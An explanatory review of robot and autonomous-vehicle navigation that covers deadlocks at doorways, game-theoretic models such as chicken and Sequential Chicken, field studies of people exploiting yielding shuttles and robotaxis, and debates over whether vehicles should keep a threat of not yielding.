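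In his thesis, Trautman answers that observations eventually override the expectation. As the robot approaches a woman who keeps walking straight, the forecast of her path narrows around that straight line. Her swerving becomes less and less probable, until the best combination of paths has the robot going around her. He reports seeing the robot do this in the dining hall.

That answer depends on having time to find out whether a person will cooperate. The Caltech robot could stop from full speed in about half a second, within roughly eight centimetres. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 12.5 metres, so it has to decide whether a pedestrian will cooperate while she is still some way off and has given little evidence either way. Emergency stops and travel times also don't show whether a customer gladly made room or moved because the robot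 kept coming, so a robot that bullied people would score well on both.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, instead estimate who is cooperating. A neural network classifies each visible pedestrian as cooperative or uncooperative based on recent movement. A second learned component sets how far ahead the robot plans, and the robot keeps a larger safety distance from people classed as uncooperative.

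All the figures in the paper come from simulation. The robot could sense people within five metres and shared the space with 20 simulated pedestrians. Either none, five or ten of them adjusted their paths to the robot, and the rest ignored it. Shi and colleagues ran 250 test cases for each of these three mixes. The table compares their method with GST-RL, the most successful of the four older methods they tested. A timeout means the robot failed to arrive in the time allowed, and is the closest measure here to freezing.

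| Cooperative pedestrians | Method | Success | Collision | Timeout | Time spent too close to someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | Shi and colleagues | 87.6% | 11.6% | 0.8% | 25.8% |
| 0 of 20 | GST-RL | 82.8% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 of 20 | Shi and colleagues | 92.0% | 7.2% | 0.8% | 23.3% |
| 5 of 20 | GST-RL | 84.8% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 12.1% |
| 10 of 20 | Shi and colleagues | 96.4% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 20.4% |
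| 10 of 20 | GST-RL | 89.6% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |

The new method almost eliminated timeouts, even when nobody cooperated, but it halved collisions only in the most cooperative crowd. With no cooperative pedestrians, it collided in 29 of 250 cases, against 25 for GST-RL, a difference small enough to be chance. It also spent about twice as much of its time closer to people than the safety distance. The robot gets through by passing people more closely, and the simulation doesn't capture whether they would object.

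Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), another of the older methods, shows how serious the original objection is. It has each party do its share of the avoiding, and its collision rate rose from 7.2% when ten of the 20 pedestrians cooperated to 24.4% when none did. Shi and colleagues' method also got worse, but less steeply, so sorting people by how they behave may well help. However, their method also changes its planning distance, and the paper leaves the tests that would separate the two effects for a later version.

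Simulated crowds may also make a planner look safer than it is. Trautman and Patel tested a version of IGP that had no collisions in a crowd simulator, but 17% of its runs were unsafe on recordings of real pedestrians. A learned planner whose developers had reported no collisions in simulation was also unsafe in 17% of runs on the recordings. Trautman and Patel blame this on simulated people who give way too easily. Recordings have the opposite flaw, since the people in them can't give way to the robot at all. Yielding too easily is more of a concern for Shi and colleagues' cooperative simulated pedestrians than for their uncooperative ones, who never yield. But the uncooperative ones ignore the robot, like someone looking at her phone, so we can learn little from them about people who see the robot and decide to make it wait.

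### Deadlock at doorways and in corridors

Two parties can both be willing to make room and still block each other. If a robot and a person meet head on in a corridor, they can pass by both keeping left or both keeping right. The term ψ depends only on distances, so it scores these two solutions equally. Trautman notes that people in this position sometimes switch from one side to the other while trying not to collide. A robot that always picks the most probable combination may do the same, because a slight movement by the person can change which combination is most probable. One customer at Caltech noticed that the robot was turning to look for a clear direction and deliberately caused a deadlock by moving round with it to stay in front.

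*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for handling such encounters. It defines a social mini-game as a situation in which every path one party prefers conflicts with every path another prefers, for longer than some minimum time. Two robots heading for the same narrow doorway are in a social mini-game unless either has an equally preferred route that avoids the other. Deadlock can occur without a crowd, since most of these encounters involve two to four parties.

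The underlying difficulty is symmetry. Two robots that reach a doorway at the same moment, with the same speed and the same aims, have two equally good solutions. If they also run the same software with no random element, they will keep making the same choice. This may be part of the trouble when driverless cars from the same company meet.

Chandra and colleagues measure symmetry by the angle between the line joining two parties and the direction of their relative motion. An angle near zero means they are on course for the same spot at the same time. If two robots approach a doorway at right angles to each other, each four metres away and moving at one metre per second, the angle is zero. If one of them slows to 0.8 metres per second, the angle becomes about six degrees, and it arrives a second after the other.

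### Preventing a deadlock or resolving it

A robot can prevent a deadlock or resolve one that has begun to form. To prevent one, its software predicts that two paths will conflict and changes the robot's movement early. If the prediction is wrong, the robot slows down or takes a detour unnecessarily. To resolve one, the software intervenes only when it detects that robots are getting stuck. This avoids needless detours but may work badly if several deadlocks form at once.

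ORCA-MAPF, one of the methods in the survey, resolves deadlocks between robots. Each robot normally uses ORCA to avoid the others. When its average speed drops below a threshold, it exchanges information with nearby robots, and each of them divides the contested area into a grid and computes a plan for the whole group. They all run the same calculation on the same information, so they arrive at the same plan without a leader. Chandra and colleagues report that in some tests this raised the success rate from 15% to 99%. The method depends on robots sharing their positions and destinations, so it can't resolve a deadlock with a pedestrian.

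Chandra and colleagues recommend prevention, along with methods that disturb people's movement as little as possible. They define a minimally invasive method as one that keeps a robot on its chosen path and changes only its speed, by the smallest amount that works. They note that people do this at doorways, where one person slows just enough for the other to go first.

### Breaking the tie

Any approach has to make the two parties' positions unequal. A fixed priority rule does this most directly. Under the right-hand rule, for example, robots give way in clockwise order. The rule is quick and needs no negotiation, but it ignores how much each party would lose by waiting. A fast robot with low priority may have to brake suddenly for a slow one. An ambulance robot should go ahead of a delivery robot whichever side it comes from, which requires a rule based on urgency. Auctions handle urgency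 by letting robots bid for the right to go first. Neither the right-hand rule nor an auction helps much with a pedestrian who doesn't know the robot is following it.

Two robots can break a deadlock by acting at random, without a shared rule. If they meet head on and each steps to its left or right at random, they have an even chance of passing on the first attempt and a 1 in 32 chance of still being stuck after five. At a doorway, choosing at random between going and waiting is riskier, because both robots will go a quarter of the time. Random waiting times are safer. If each robot waits for up to two seconds, and one needs a half-second lead for the other to see that it is going first, they will tie again about 44% of the time. Repeated pauses are tolerable between machines, but a person facing the robot can't tell what it will do next. Chandra and colleagues also warn that strictly random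 paths can lead to deadlocks in tight spaces.

A robot that slows down early can give way with a smaller change of speed. In the doorway example, a robot that slows by a fifth when it is four metres away lets the other through a second ahead. If it waits until it is one metre away, it has to halve its speed to create the same gap, and if it waits until the doorway, it has to stop. Slowing early also gives a person more time to see who is going first.

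Robots that slow down early still need a way to decide which of them should slow. If both reduce their speed by a fifth, they still reach the doorway together, only later. One possible rule is that the robot further from the doorway gives way, even if the difference is small. This fails when their distances are so similar that measurement errors make each robot judge itself further away and both give way, so they would still need a priority rule or a random delay for the closest cases.

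When a robot and a person meet, a designer can avoid the question of who goes first by making the robot slow down every time. That settles any tie in which the person wants to go first, but people can then exploit the robot.

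## The game of chicken: what happens when a machine always yields

How badly people can exploit a machine that always yields depends on what each side loses by waiting and by colliding. Game theorists study such contests with the game of chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. At the crossing, the pedestrian and the car each choose to go or yield without knowing the other's choice. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a side that yields loses 5 seconds, a side that goes while the other yields loses nothing, and a collision is counted as a loss of 100 seconds for each side.

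| Cost to pedestrian, cost to car | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |
| Pedestrian goes | 0, 5 | 100, 100 |

Each party does best by doing the opposite of the other. The game therefore has two equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither party gains by changing only its own) in which one side always goes and the other always yields. A right-of-way rule determines which side goes.

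In a third equilibrium, both sides act at random. This is stable only if going and yielding cost each of them the same on average. If the car goes with probability q, going costs the pedestrian 100q seconds and yielding costs her 5, so

100 × q = 5, which gives q = 0.05

The losses are the same for the car, so she must also go with probability 0.05. Both then yield in about 90% of encounters (0.95 × 0.95), causing a standoff, and both go and collide in 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). In the remaining 9.5%, one goes while the other waits. Each side loses 5 seconds on average, as much as if it had always yielded. With a rule about who goes first, they would lose a combined 5 seconds and never collide.

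Now suppose the car always yields. The pedestrian loses nothing by going and 5 seconds by waiting, so her best reply is always to go. The car can't do better than yield in any single encounter, because once she is going it must lose either 5 seconds or 100. But it loses those 5 seconds with every pedestrian. At one pedestrian a minute, its passengers would hardly notice the delay, but at twelve a minute the waits would fill all 60 seconds and the car would never move.

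### Millard-Ball's argument

Adam Millard-Ball, then at UC Santa Cruz, applied this reasoning to whole cities in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He summarises the argument in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). He writes that on most streets today, pedestrians yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision and can't rule out a drunk or inattentive driver. If one driver in ten failed to stop, a pedestrian in the game above would lose 10 seconds on average by stepping out, twice as much as by waiting.

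Automated cars would remove that risk. They don't drink or lose concentration, and their developers program them to obey traffic law and avoid danger. Pedestrians would already know this or, according to The Register's (2016) account of the paper, learn it when they met the cars. Millard-Ball expects that they would then cross in front of automated cars whenever they liked. The cars would be slow in dense city centres, so people would have less reason to use them there and might walk or cycle instead. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares riding in an automated car to driving down a street full of unsupervised five-year-olds.

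For this to happen, pedestrians must be able to recognise an automated car. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that automated cars will arrive gradually, so pedestrians may wait because they can't tell which cars have human drivers. If one human driver in ten doesn't stop and automated cars always do, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart should step out only once more than half the cars are automated. *Understanding interactions between Automated Road Transport Systems and other road users* (Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2019) notes that Mercedes and Volvo worried for this reason about making automated cars too obvious. Rojas, the Austin driver who cuts off Waymos, can evidently recognise them.

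The car must also be able to stop in time, and Millard-Ball limits his claim to places where sight lines and speeds allow this. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it will hit someone who steps out eight metres ahead even if it is programmed always to yield.

Finally, the argument works only if nothing else deters people from crossing. A pedestrian who would feel rude making a car stop may prefer to wait the 5 seconds, so local customs may still matter, although Scientific American concludes from the argument that they will be irrelevant. Laws and street design can also change her choice. Millard-Ball himself says planners could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, putting up fences and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly.

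### What people do around shuttles, delivery robots and robotaxis

Madigan and colleagues analysed about 23 hours of video from a trial of small driverless shuttles in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. The shuttles travelled at 7 to 14 km/h. The team sorted 516 encounters by what the other road user did.

| Road user's behaviour | La Rochelle | Trikala |
|---|---|---|
| Passed alongside the shuttle | 140 | 85 |
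| Crossed in front of it | 61 | 125 |
| Changed course | 27 | 36 |
| Stopped to let it go first | 15 | 22 |
| "Tested" it | 2 | 3 |

In the five tests, a teenage girl stuck out her leg, two men on separate occasions jumped in front of a shuttle to see if it would stop, two boys ran backwards and forwards ahead of one, and another man seemed to be communicating with the operator on board. These tests made up about 1% of encounters, or one test every 4.8 hours. Soni and Fox (2026) cite this study in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* to support the claim that pedestrians quickly learn they can push in front of a robot at any time. The video doesn't show that, and many of the people in it had probably met a shuttle only once or twice, so they had little chance to learn it.

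The low count doesn't rule out exploitation either. A pedestrian who calmly crossed because they knew the shuttle would stop would be counted among the 186 people who crossed in front, not among the five who tested it. The study also had no human-driven vehicles for comparison.

The shuttles did not always yield either. In Trikala they had priority at every intersection and did not have to obey traffic lights, and one apparently failed to stop completely at a zebra crossing. Nine people at zebra crossings there stopped for a shuttle although they should have had priority, three times as many as the team would expect if the type of road made no difference. The coders also identified 14 near misses in 23 hours, so people had good reason to hesitate. Madigan and colleagues put the rate at roughly one every three hours, but these figures work out to about one every 100 minutes.

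The evidence that drivers exploit yielding machines is clearer. Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau (2021), in *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?*, filmed Norwegian shuttles and found other road users overtaking them dangerously or not giving way, though the shuttles' own abrupt stops were also a hazard. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) quotes a passenger who said that the robotaxi "doesn't dare to compete for lanes" and that other cars dare to cut in front of it. This is one passenger's impression, but it fits Rojas's account of what he does at stop signs. Drivers may be readier than pedestrians to try this because a misjudgment is more likely to damage their car than to injure them. In the survey described earlier, hardly anyone said they would cross at once in front of a driverless car.

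Some people attack robotaxis for reasons other than wanting to go first. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that two vandals attacked an immobilised Waymo in San Francisco in May 2026 with a rider, Sherman Watson, inside. For about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. The attack shows what a passenger may face when a car can't get away from attackers, though it isn't exploitation as defined here. It also shows that cameras are a limited deterrent, because Waymo refused to give Watson its footage and the police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless the company wanted to press charges. In 2025, however, police arrested a man over four alleged attacks on Waymos.

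With delivery robots, people are often the ones who yield. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), Cheon and Shin followed delivery robots through two districts of Seoul for more than 120 hours and found that pedestrians routinely made way. They call this "robot privilege" and count it as part of the human effort that makes the robots look autonomous. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that earlier studies repeatedly found bystanders clearing space for robots and adapting to their movement.

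People in Seoul stepped aside for the robots without any threat of injury. The comparison with cars is imperfect, because stepping round a robot on a pavement may take only a second, the robots ask people to let them pass, and human operators walked nearby, dressed to blend in with the crowd. Even so, people who give way to a slow robot out of courtesy or habit are not playing the game that Millard-Ball describes. Some drivers clearly exploit robotaxis, but none of these studies measured how common this is or whether it increases as people get used to the machines.

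### Sequential Chicken

In one-shot chicken, each side chooses once, but pedestrians and drivers keep adjusting as they approach each other. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) therefore turns the game into a series of games, now called Sequential Chicken. The model divides both paths into boxes and time into turns. In state (y, x), the car is y boxes from the point where the paths cross and the pedestrian is x boxes from it. On each turn, both simultaneously choose to go slow, which moves them one box, or fast, which moves them two. If both are in the last two boxes (numbered 1 and 0) at the same time, both incur the crash penalty. Otherwise they lose only the time they take to get through.

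The value of a state, v(y, x), is what each party can expect if both play an equilibrium from there on:

v(y, x) = value of the 2 × 2 game with outcomes v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2), v(y−2, x−1) and v(y−2, x−2)

All four outcomes are states nearer the crossing point, so a program can begin with the final states and work backwards.

If both players go fast from state (3, 3), they reach (1, 1) and crash. If both go slow, they reach (2, 2), where every move ends in a crash. They miss each other only if one goes slow and the other fast. Neither knows what the other will choose, so at equilibrium each picks fast or slow with nearly equal probability, and they crash about half the time. With a crash penalty of 100 seconds, (3, 3) is therefore worth about −50 seconds to each player. The program then uses this value to solve (4, 4), since the players reach (3, 3) from there if both go slow.

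When the two are far apart, each has a small chance of slowing on each turn, and this chance rises towards one half as they get closer. Once one slows and the other doesn't, the tie is broken and both go fast from then on. The one in front passes first.

Fox and colleagues found that if position is the only signal, optimal play must include some chance of a collision. This result depends partly on the rules of their model, Sequential Chicken, which don't let anyone stop, swerve or wave. One-shot chicken produces a standoff 90% of the time, but Sequential Chicken can't produce one because both parties always keep moving. A real car can stop, and Fox and colleagues suggest that other kinds of signal could make collisions less likely.

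The models also give different results when a crash is worse for the pedestrian than for the car. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* reports that in Sequential Chicken the weaker party then yields more often. Soni and Fox instead describe the pedestrian behaving the same and the car yielding less, but in both accounts the car gains. In one-shot chicken, the car yields more. Suppose a crash is as bad for the pedestrian as losing 10,000 seconds, and still as bad for the car as losing 100. In the random equilibrium, the pedestrian goes once in 20 encounters, as before, but because she has so much to lose, the car goes only once in 2,000.

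### An experiment with a real vehicle

Soni and Fox had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a one-person vehicle that played Sequential Chicken. For safety, they limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. They also slowed the pedestrians by making them put a foot in every floor tile. A passenger held down a switch and could cut the motors by letting go. Printed instructions told participants that the vehicle might let them pass or try to pass first, and that they would count as "dead" and fail the crossing if the passenger had to stop the vehicle.

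Of the 5,773 data points the vehicle recorded, 572 were contested, meaning that the vehicle and pedestrian would have collided at their current speeds. Pedestrians eventually won 57% of these and the vehicle 43%. These figures are a poor guide to who would win on a street, because the passenger adjusted the starting positions to get close contests, which pushed the results towards an even split. The vehicle started the next crossing nearer after a pedestrian won and further away after she lost.

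The researchers then found that a crash penalty of 3 seconds best explained when people slowed down. With this value, the model closely matched people's cumulative chance of having yielded, which rose from about zero at four metres to almost 100% near the crossing point. The model was less accurate within the last metre, where it predicted that people would slow about half the time, but nearly all of them did.

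A crash penalty of 3 seconds is far too low for a real collision. In one-shot chicken, a pedestrian with that penalty would never give up 5 seconds to yield. Soni and Fox expected a value in the millions of seconds for a real collision, and they give several reasons why theirs is so low. At such slow speeds, contact was unlikely to hurt anyone. Participants also knew that the passenger could intervene. The passenger made three emergency stops, and all three pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would otherwise have been less aggressive. The penalty also applies whenever both parties are in the same box, even if they don't touch, so some of the 3 seconds may reflect the discomfort of a near miss.

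Earlier experiments suggest that the setting strongly affects the crash penalty. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles* reports a penalty of around 3 seconds for pairs of people walking towards each other in a laboratory, but a nearly infinite one for people facing a virtual car in a headset. Soni and Fox call their work the first real-world validation of the virtual-reality results. It may support the general pattern of yielding, but its crash penalty is very different from the one found in virtual reality.

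The study can't show how people would treat a car at ordinary speed. It also can't show that a vehicle makes more progress by sometimes refusing to yield, because it didn't include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison. Participants read beforehand how the vehicle would behave, so the study doesn't test whether people learn to exploit a cautious machine.

### Should a vehicle keep a threat?

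Charles Fox, who worked on both the original model and the experiment, thinks a vehicle needs a small but credible threat of not yielding. He argued this in a consultation on automated vehicles by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales. The commissions had asked whether a vehicle should ever be allowed to "edge through" pedestrians, with some chance of injuring anyone who didn't move. Of the 125 who answered, about 60 were strongly against and about 30 made arguments in favour, mostly with conditions.

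Without such a threat, Fox argued, people would take priority over the vehicle every time. The threat could be very small. If a pedestrian would give up a million seconds to avoid being hit, and a car failed to yield once in 200,000 encounters, stepping out would be as bad for her, on average, as waiting 5 seconds. At any higher rate, she would do better to wait. Two other respondents, the law firm Mills & Reeve and the self-driving company FiveAI, argued that people who step in front of cars already accept some risk. Wayve, another developer, expected that edging through would probably be necessary in most city centres.

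But if a million people stepped out anyway, a car with that policy would hit about five of them. Some would be people the threat could not deter, because they had not noticed it or could not move. Respondents mentioned blind and deafblind pedestrians and wheelchair users. The Freight Transport Association accepted edging through people who were already moving but opposed it where they were standing still. The charity Sustrans objected that the idea put cars above people.

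There is a legal objection too. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles*, which Fox co-wrote, acknowledges that if a car killed someone because its programmers had decided it should sometimes not stop, a court might treat the death as premeditated. A momentarily distracted human driver poses a similar risk to pedestrians but hasn't planned it.

Manufacturers might also want their cars to pose a bigger threat than they need to. Fox told the consultation that a carmaker with an assertive, masculine brand had shown interest in making its vehicles behave in keeping with its image. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, feared that companies would compete by making their cars cut in more aggressively. Threatening a collision is bullying as defined here, however rarely the car carries out the threat, because the pedestrian bears the risk unless she gives in. Fox's argument shows that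 always yielding has drawbacks, but the field evidence doesn't show that they are serious enough to justify hitting anyone.

*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles* calls deliberate crashes unethical and proposes a milder penalty, in which a vehicle could briefly intrude on a pedestrian's personal space. This makes people uncomfortable without hurting them. The anthropologist Edward Hall put the personal zone at 0.45 to 1.2 metres from the body and the social zone at 1.2 to 3.6 metres. In the model, a frequent small penalty can have the same effect as a rare, severe one. If an intrusion felt as bad as losing 10 seconds, pedestrians would be better off waiting 5 seconds only if the vehicle intruded on more than half of those who stepped out.

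The advantage is that the vehicle never needs to hit anyone, and people already move closer to one another to get through a crowd. But the penalty may be too weak. If the 3 seconds in Soni and Fox's experiment really measures the discomfort of a close approach, even a vehicle that intruded every time wouldn't deter a person who stood to save 5 seconds. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) found that people in Seoul who kept their distance from one another often kept none from delivery robots, and some casually opened the lids of parked ones. They might not mind at all if one of these robots came too close.

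Intrusion may also be less safe than it sounds. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles* divides the space around a pedestrian into three zones, according to who can still prevent a collision. In the outermost zone, she can get clear by herself. In the "trust zone", she can't escape but the vehicle can still stop. In the "crash zone", closest to her, neither can prevent a collision. For a vehicle moving at walking speed, the paper matches the trust zone to Hall's social zone and the crash zone to his personal zone. If that is right, a vehicle heading straight at her is already too close to stop by the time it enters her personal space. It would have to intrude from the trust zone instead, where her safety depends entirely on its software and brakes. She would still be at risk, though less than in a planned collision.

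Fines could discourage exploitation without using the vehicle as a weapon. In the game, if a pedestrian considers a fine as bad as losing 1,000 seconds, a 1% chance of it equals an average loss of 10 seconds, so the pedestrian is better off waiting 5 seconds. Several respondents to the consultation wanted a new offence of obstructing automated vehicles, with the cars' sensors providing evidence. Sustrans opposed any law that would stop people crossing where they wish, and a group of rights-of-way managers pointed out that many rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk on the carriageway.

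Cities could also accept that automated vehicles will yield to pedestrians. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers suggested routing the vehicles away from crowds, and Millard-Ball proposes more pedestrian streets, with drop-off points at the edges of busy commercial districts. Passengers would have to walk the last stretch, but their cars would have to yield to fewer people.

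## Planning around people who react to the machine

On a road, one side often moves first and the other sees it and responds, whereas in the game of chicken both choose at the same moment. A car can therefore influence other drivers through its own movements, but planners have traditionally just forecast where everyone would go and kept out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that this approach makes a car defensive and hard to read. It may also be less safe than it sounds. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, cite an analysis of Californian incidents involving automated cars. In 57% of the crashes, a human driver rear-ended the automated car, often because it did something the driver hadn't expected.

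### The leader-follower planner

Sadigh and her colleagues treat driving as a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The leader commits to a plan, and the follower sees it and makes the best reply. The leader can work out that reply in advance, so it picks the plan whose reply suits it best. With the car as leader, the planner has to solve one optimisation inside another:

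reply(c) = the driver's plan d with the highest R_driver(c, d)

car's choice = the car's plan c with the highest R_car(c, reply(c))

R_driver and R_car are rewards, which score how well things turn out for each party.

Suppose a car is stuck in a slow lane and could merge ahead of a driver in the next lane. The numbers in this example are invented. If the car stays in its lane, neither it nor the driver gains or loses anything. If it merges and the driver brakes, the car saves 4 seconds and the driver loses 6. If it merges and the driver doesn't brake, they collide, which counts as a loss of 100 seconds for each. The planner first solves the inner problem, which is how the driver would best respond to a merge. The driver would brake, because losing 6 seconds is better than losing 100. The planner then solves the outer problem, which is whether to merge. The car merges because that saves it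 4 seconds and staying saves nothing.

A real planner chooses steering and acceleration from moment to moment, so it has far too many plans to list. It starts with one plan and improves it through small changes, each of which affects the car's reward in two ways:

change in R_car = direct effect of the car's new movement + effect of the driver's changed reply

A planner that treats people as moving obstacles ignores how their actions change in response to the car's. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) calculates this change by implicit differentiation, a method for finding how the solution to a problem shifts when its inputs change slightly. The car replans at every step, in close to real time.

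The planner also needs a model of what drivers care about. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the driver's reward as a weighted sum of hand-picked features, such as the distance to the lane boundaries and to other cars. Her team recorded people in a driving simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that would make their driving close to optimal.

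The 2016 planner produced several manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down. It blocked two lanes so that the driver would move to a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. In a user study where people drove the other car, the results suggested that the planner could change their driving as intended. However, a driver who slowed down willingly and one who slowed down in alarm would both count as successes.

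If designers reward the car when the other driver goes first, the same mathematics makes it back up politely at the junction, so a leader need not be selfish.

### How the planner can bully

When designers reward the car only for its own progress, the outer problem omits the driver's loss. The planner uses that loss only to predict whether the driver will brake. If the merge delayed the driver by 60 seconds instead of 6, braking would still be better than crashing, and the car would still merge to save its 4 seconds. The planner exploits the driver's wish to avoid a crash, which is bullying as defined here. There are two equilibria in which one side goes and the other yields, and a selfish leader always picks the one that favours it. The car could predict more confidently that a pedestrian would give way, because she has even more to lose.

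The prediction also assumes that the driver has noticed the car and will comply. If the driver fails to react with probability q, merging is worth

4 × (1 − q) − 100 × q

to the car, which is above zero only if q is below about 3.8%. Sadigh's 2020 article shows a simulated car abandoning a merge after sensing that the driver is distracted. That helps when the car can detect distraction. But the 3.8% reflects only what a crash would cost the car, although the driver would be in the same crash.

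The inner problem is also unrealistic because the driver in it responds to the car's whole plan, while a real driver sees only how the plan begins. When a car drifts towards the lane line, she can't tell whether it will cross it or move back.

One way to reduce this selfishness is to penalise the car for making other drivers worse off. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) do this by adding a courtesy term to the car's objective. If the term has weight λ, the car in the example merges only if 4 is greater than 6λ, so any λ above two thirds stops it from merging. Sun and colleagues found that a courteous car left people more space when merging in front of them, and that the term helped explain how people drove in recordings of real traffic.

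### Social value orientation

Schwarting and colleagues borrow a similar weighting from psychology. Social value orientation (SVO) describes how a person divides rewards between themselves and someone else. They express it as an angle, φ:

utility = cos φ × own gain + sin φ × other's gain

At 0 degrees, a person values only their own gain. At 45 degrees, they value their own and the other person's gain equally, and at 90 degrees, they value only the other person's. A negative angle describes someone who benefits from the other's loss.

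In the merge, the car gains 4 seconds and the driver loses 6, so the utility of merging is 4 cos φ − 6 sin φ. This is positive only if tan φ is less than 4/6, so φ must be below about 34 degrees.

| Orientation | φ | Utility of merging | Does the car merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | 7.1 | Yes |
| Egoistic | 0° | 4.0 | Yes |
| Mildly considerate | 30° | 0.5 | Yes |
| Prosocial | 45° | −1.4 | No |
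| Altruistic | 90° | −6.0 | No |

A prosocial car, at 45 degrees, merges whenever this saves it more time than it delays the driver. If the merge delayed the driver by only 1 second, the threshold would rise to about 76 degrees and the car would go. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) similarly uses a planner that maximises a joint reward for both vehicles. An altruistic car would never merge if doing so delayed anyone at all, so it might stay stuck indefinitely in heavy traffic.

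The same formula can help a car predict other drivers. Schwarting and colleagues note that about half of people are prosocial and 40% individualistic, so a model that treats everyone as selfish will often be wrong. Their software predicts the path a driver would take at each of several angles and compares these with the driver's actual path. If an oncoming driver starts to brake while the car waits to turn left, a prosocial angle fits best, and the car can expect a gap.

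The team tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101, measuring error as the average squared distance between predicted and actual positions. Compared with a baseline that modelled each driver alone, a game between purely selfish drivers reduced the error by about 5%. Using the best fixed angle reduced it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%. Adding drivers' regard for others to the game therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Because the errors are squared, the 25% reduction means that the typical distance fell by about 13%.

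But an estimated angle can be misleading. A driver who doesn't brake because she hasn't seen the car looks just like a selfish one. The reason may not matter for predicting the next second of her path, but it matters a lot if the car is about to push in, because a selfish driver will still brake to avoid a crash, while one who hasn't seen the car may not.

The designers also have to choose an angle for the car. Schwarting and colleagues suggest a prosocial one may be desirable, but they also say the car could become more competitive while merging, as human drivers do, or the user could set the angle. An owner in a hurry would have good reason to set it to zero.

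### Planning for several types of driver

So far the car has known, or at least settled on, what kind of driver it faces. In a Bayesian game, each party has a type, such as "hurried" or "patient", which determines what it wants. The others know only how likely each type is. The car then scores a plan by averaging over the types:

value of a plan = sum over types of P(type) × R_car(plan, that type's reply)

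Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, report that researchers often use Bayesian or leader-follower games for highway merges, where the car has little time and doesn't know whether the driver beside it will yield. In a Bayesian game, the car estimates the probability that the other driver will yield and updates it by Bayes' rule as that driver moves.

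These games take a lot of computing because each type of each driver counts as a separate player. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine all the players' problems into one. At a simulated junction with three cars and 25 types in total, its planner took 0.18 seconds on a server. A general-purpose game solver had not finished after 600 seconds.

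They also ran 500 simulations each of a merge and a junction, comparing their Bayesian planner with one that assumed the most likely type. In one example, the second planner estimated a 51% chance that the other cars were slow and tried to pass in front of them. They were fast, and it crashed. The Bayesian planner allowed for both possibilities and got through safely. The table gives the smallest distance between the planner's car and the others in each run, averaged across runs.

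| Planner | Junction | Merge |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on the likeliest type, fixed beliefs | 2.39 m | 2.12 m |
| Plans for all types, fixed beliefs | 2.83 m | 2.35 m |
| Bets on the likeliest type, updates beliefs | 2.87 m | 2.20 m |
| Plans for all types, updates beliefs | 2.95 m | 2.32 m |

At the junction, updating beliefs helped about as much as planning for every type. Huang and colleagues then tried their planner on small robots moving at about 0.15 metres per second, and it produced each plan in about 0.05 seconds.

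The simulated drivers were unusually easy to deal with because they knew everyone's intents and followed an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out sensor noise and people's imperfect rationality. It also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about everyone else. The step that combines the players' problems works only if their objectives penalize a close approach equally, which is reasonable for two similar cars but not for a car and a pedestrian.

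### Acting to gain information

A car that is unsure what a driver will do can act to find out. In the merge example, suppose the software estimates a 20% chance that the driver won't make room. That is far above the 3.8% threshold, so the car should stay in its lane. But it could first edge towards the lane line and see whether the driver slows down. Suppose that 90% of drivers who would make room slow down at this point, and only 10% of the others do. If the driver slows, the chance that she won't make room falls to 2.7%, and the car merges. Otherwise the chance rises to 69%, and the car stays in its lane.

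Sadigh, Landolfi, Sastry and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, built a planner that devises such tests itself. In one case, the car inched forward at a junction to see whether it could go. The planner identified people's driving style and attentiveness significantly better than passive observation did, which also made the car more efficient.

When the car edges over to test whether a driver will make room, she may brake for a merge that never happens. If she is distracted, she may look up to find the car drifting towards her. A larger crash penalty can make the car disturb drivers more, because it needs stronger evidence before it merges. If a crash counts as a loss of 10,000 seconds, the car should merge only when the chance that the driver won't make room is below about 0.04%. If that chance starts at 20%, the car would need three tests in a row, each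 followed by the driver slowing, even if each test provided fresh evidence.

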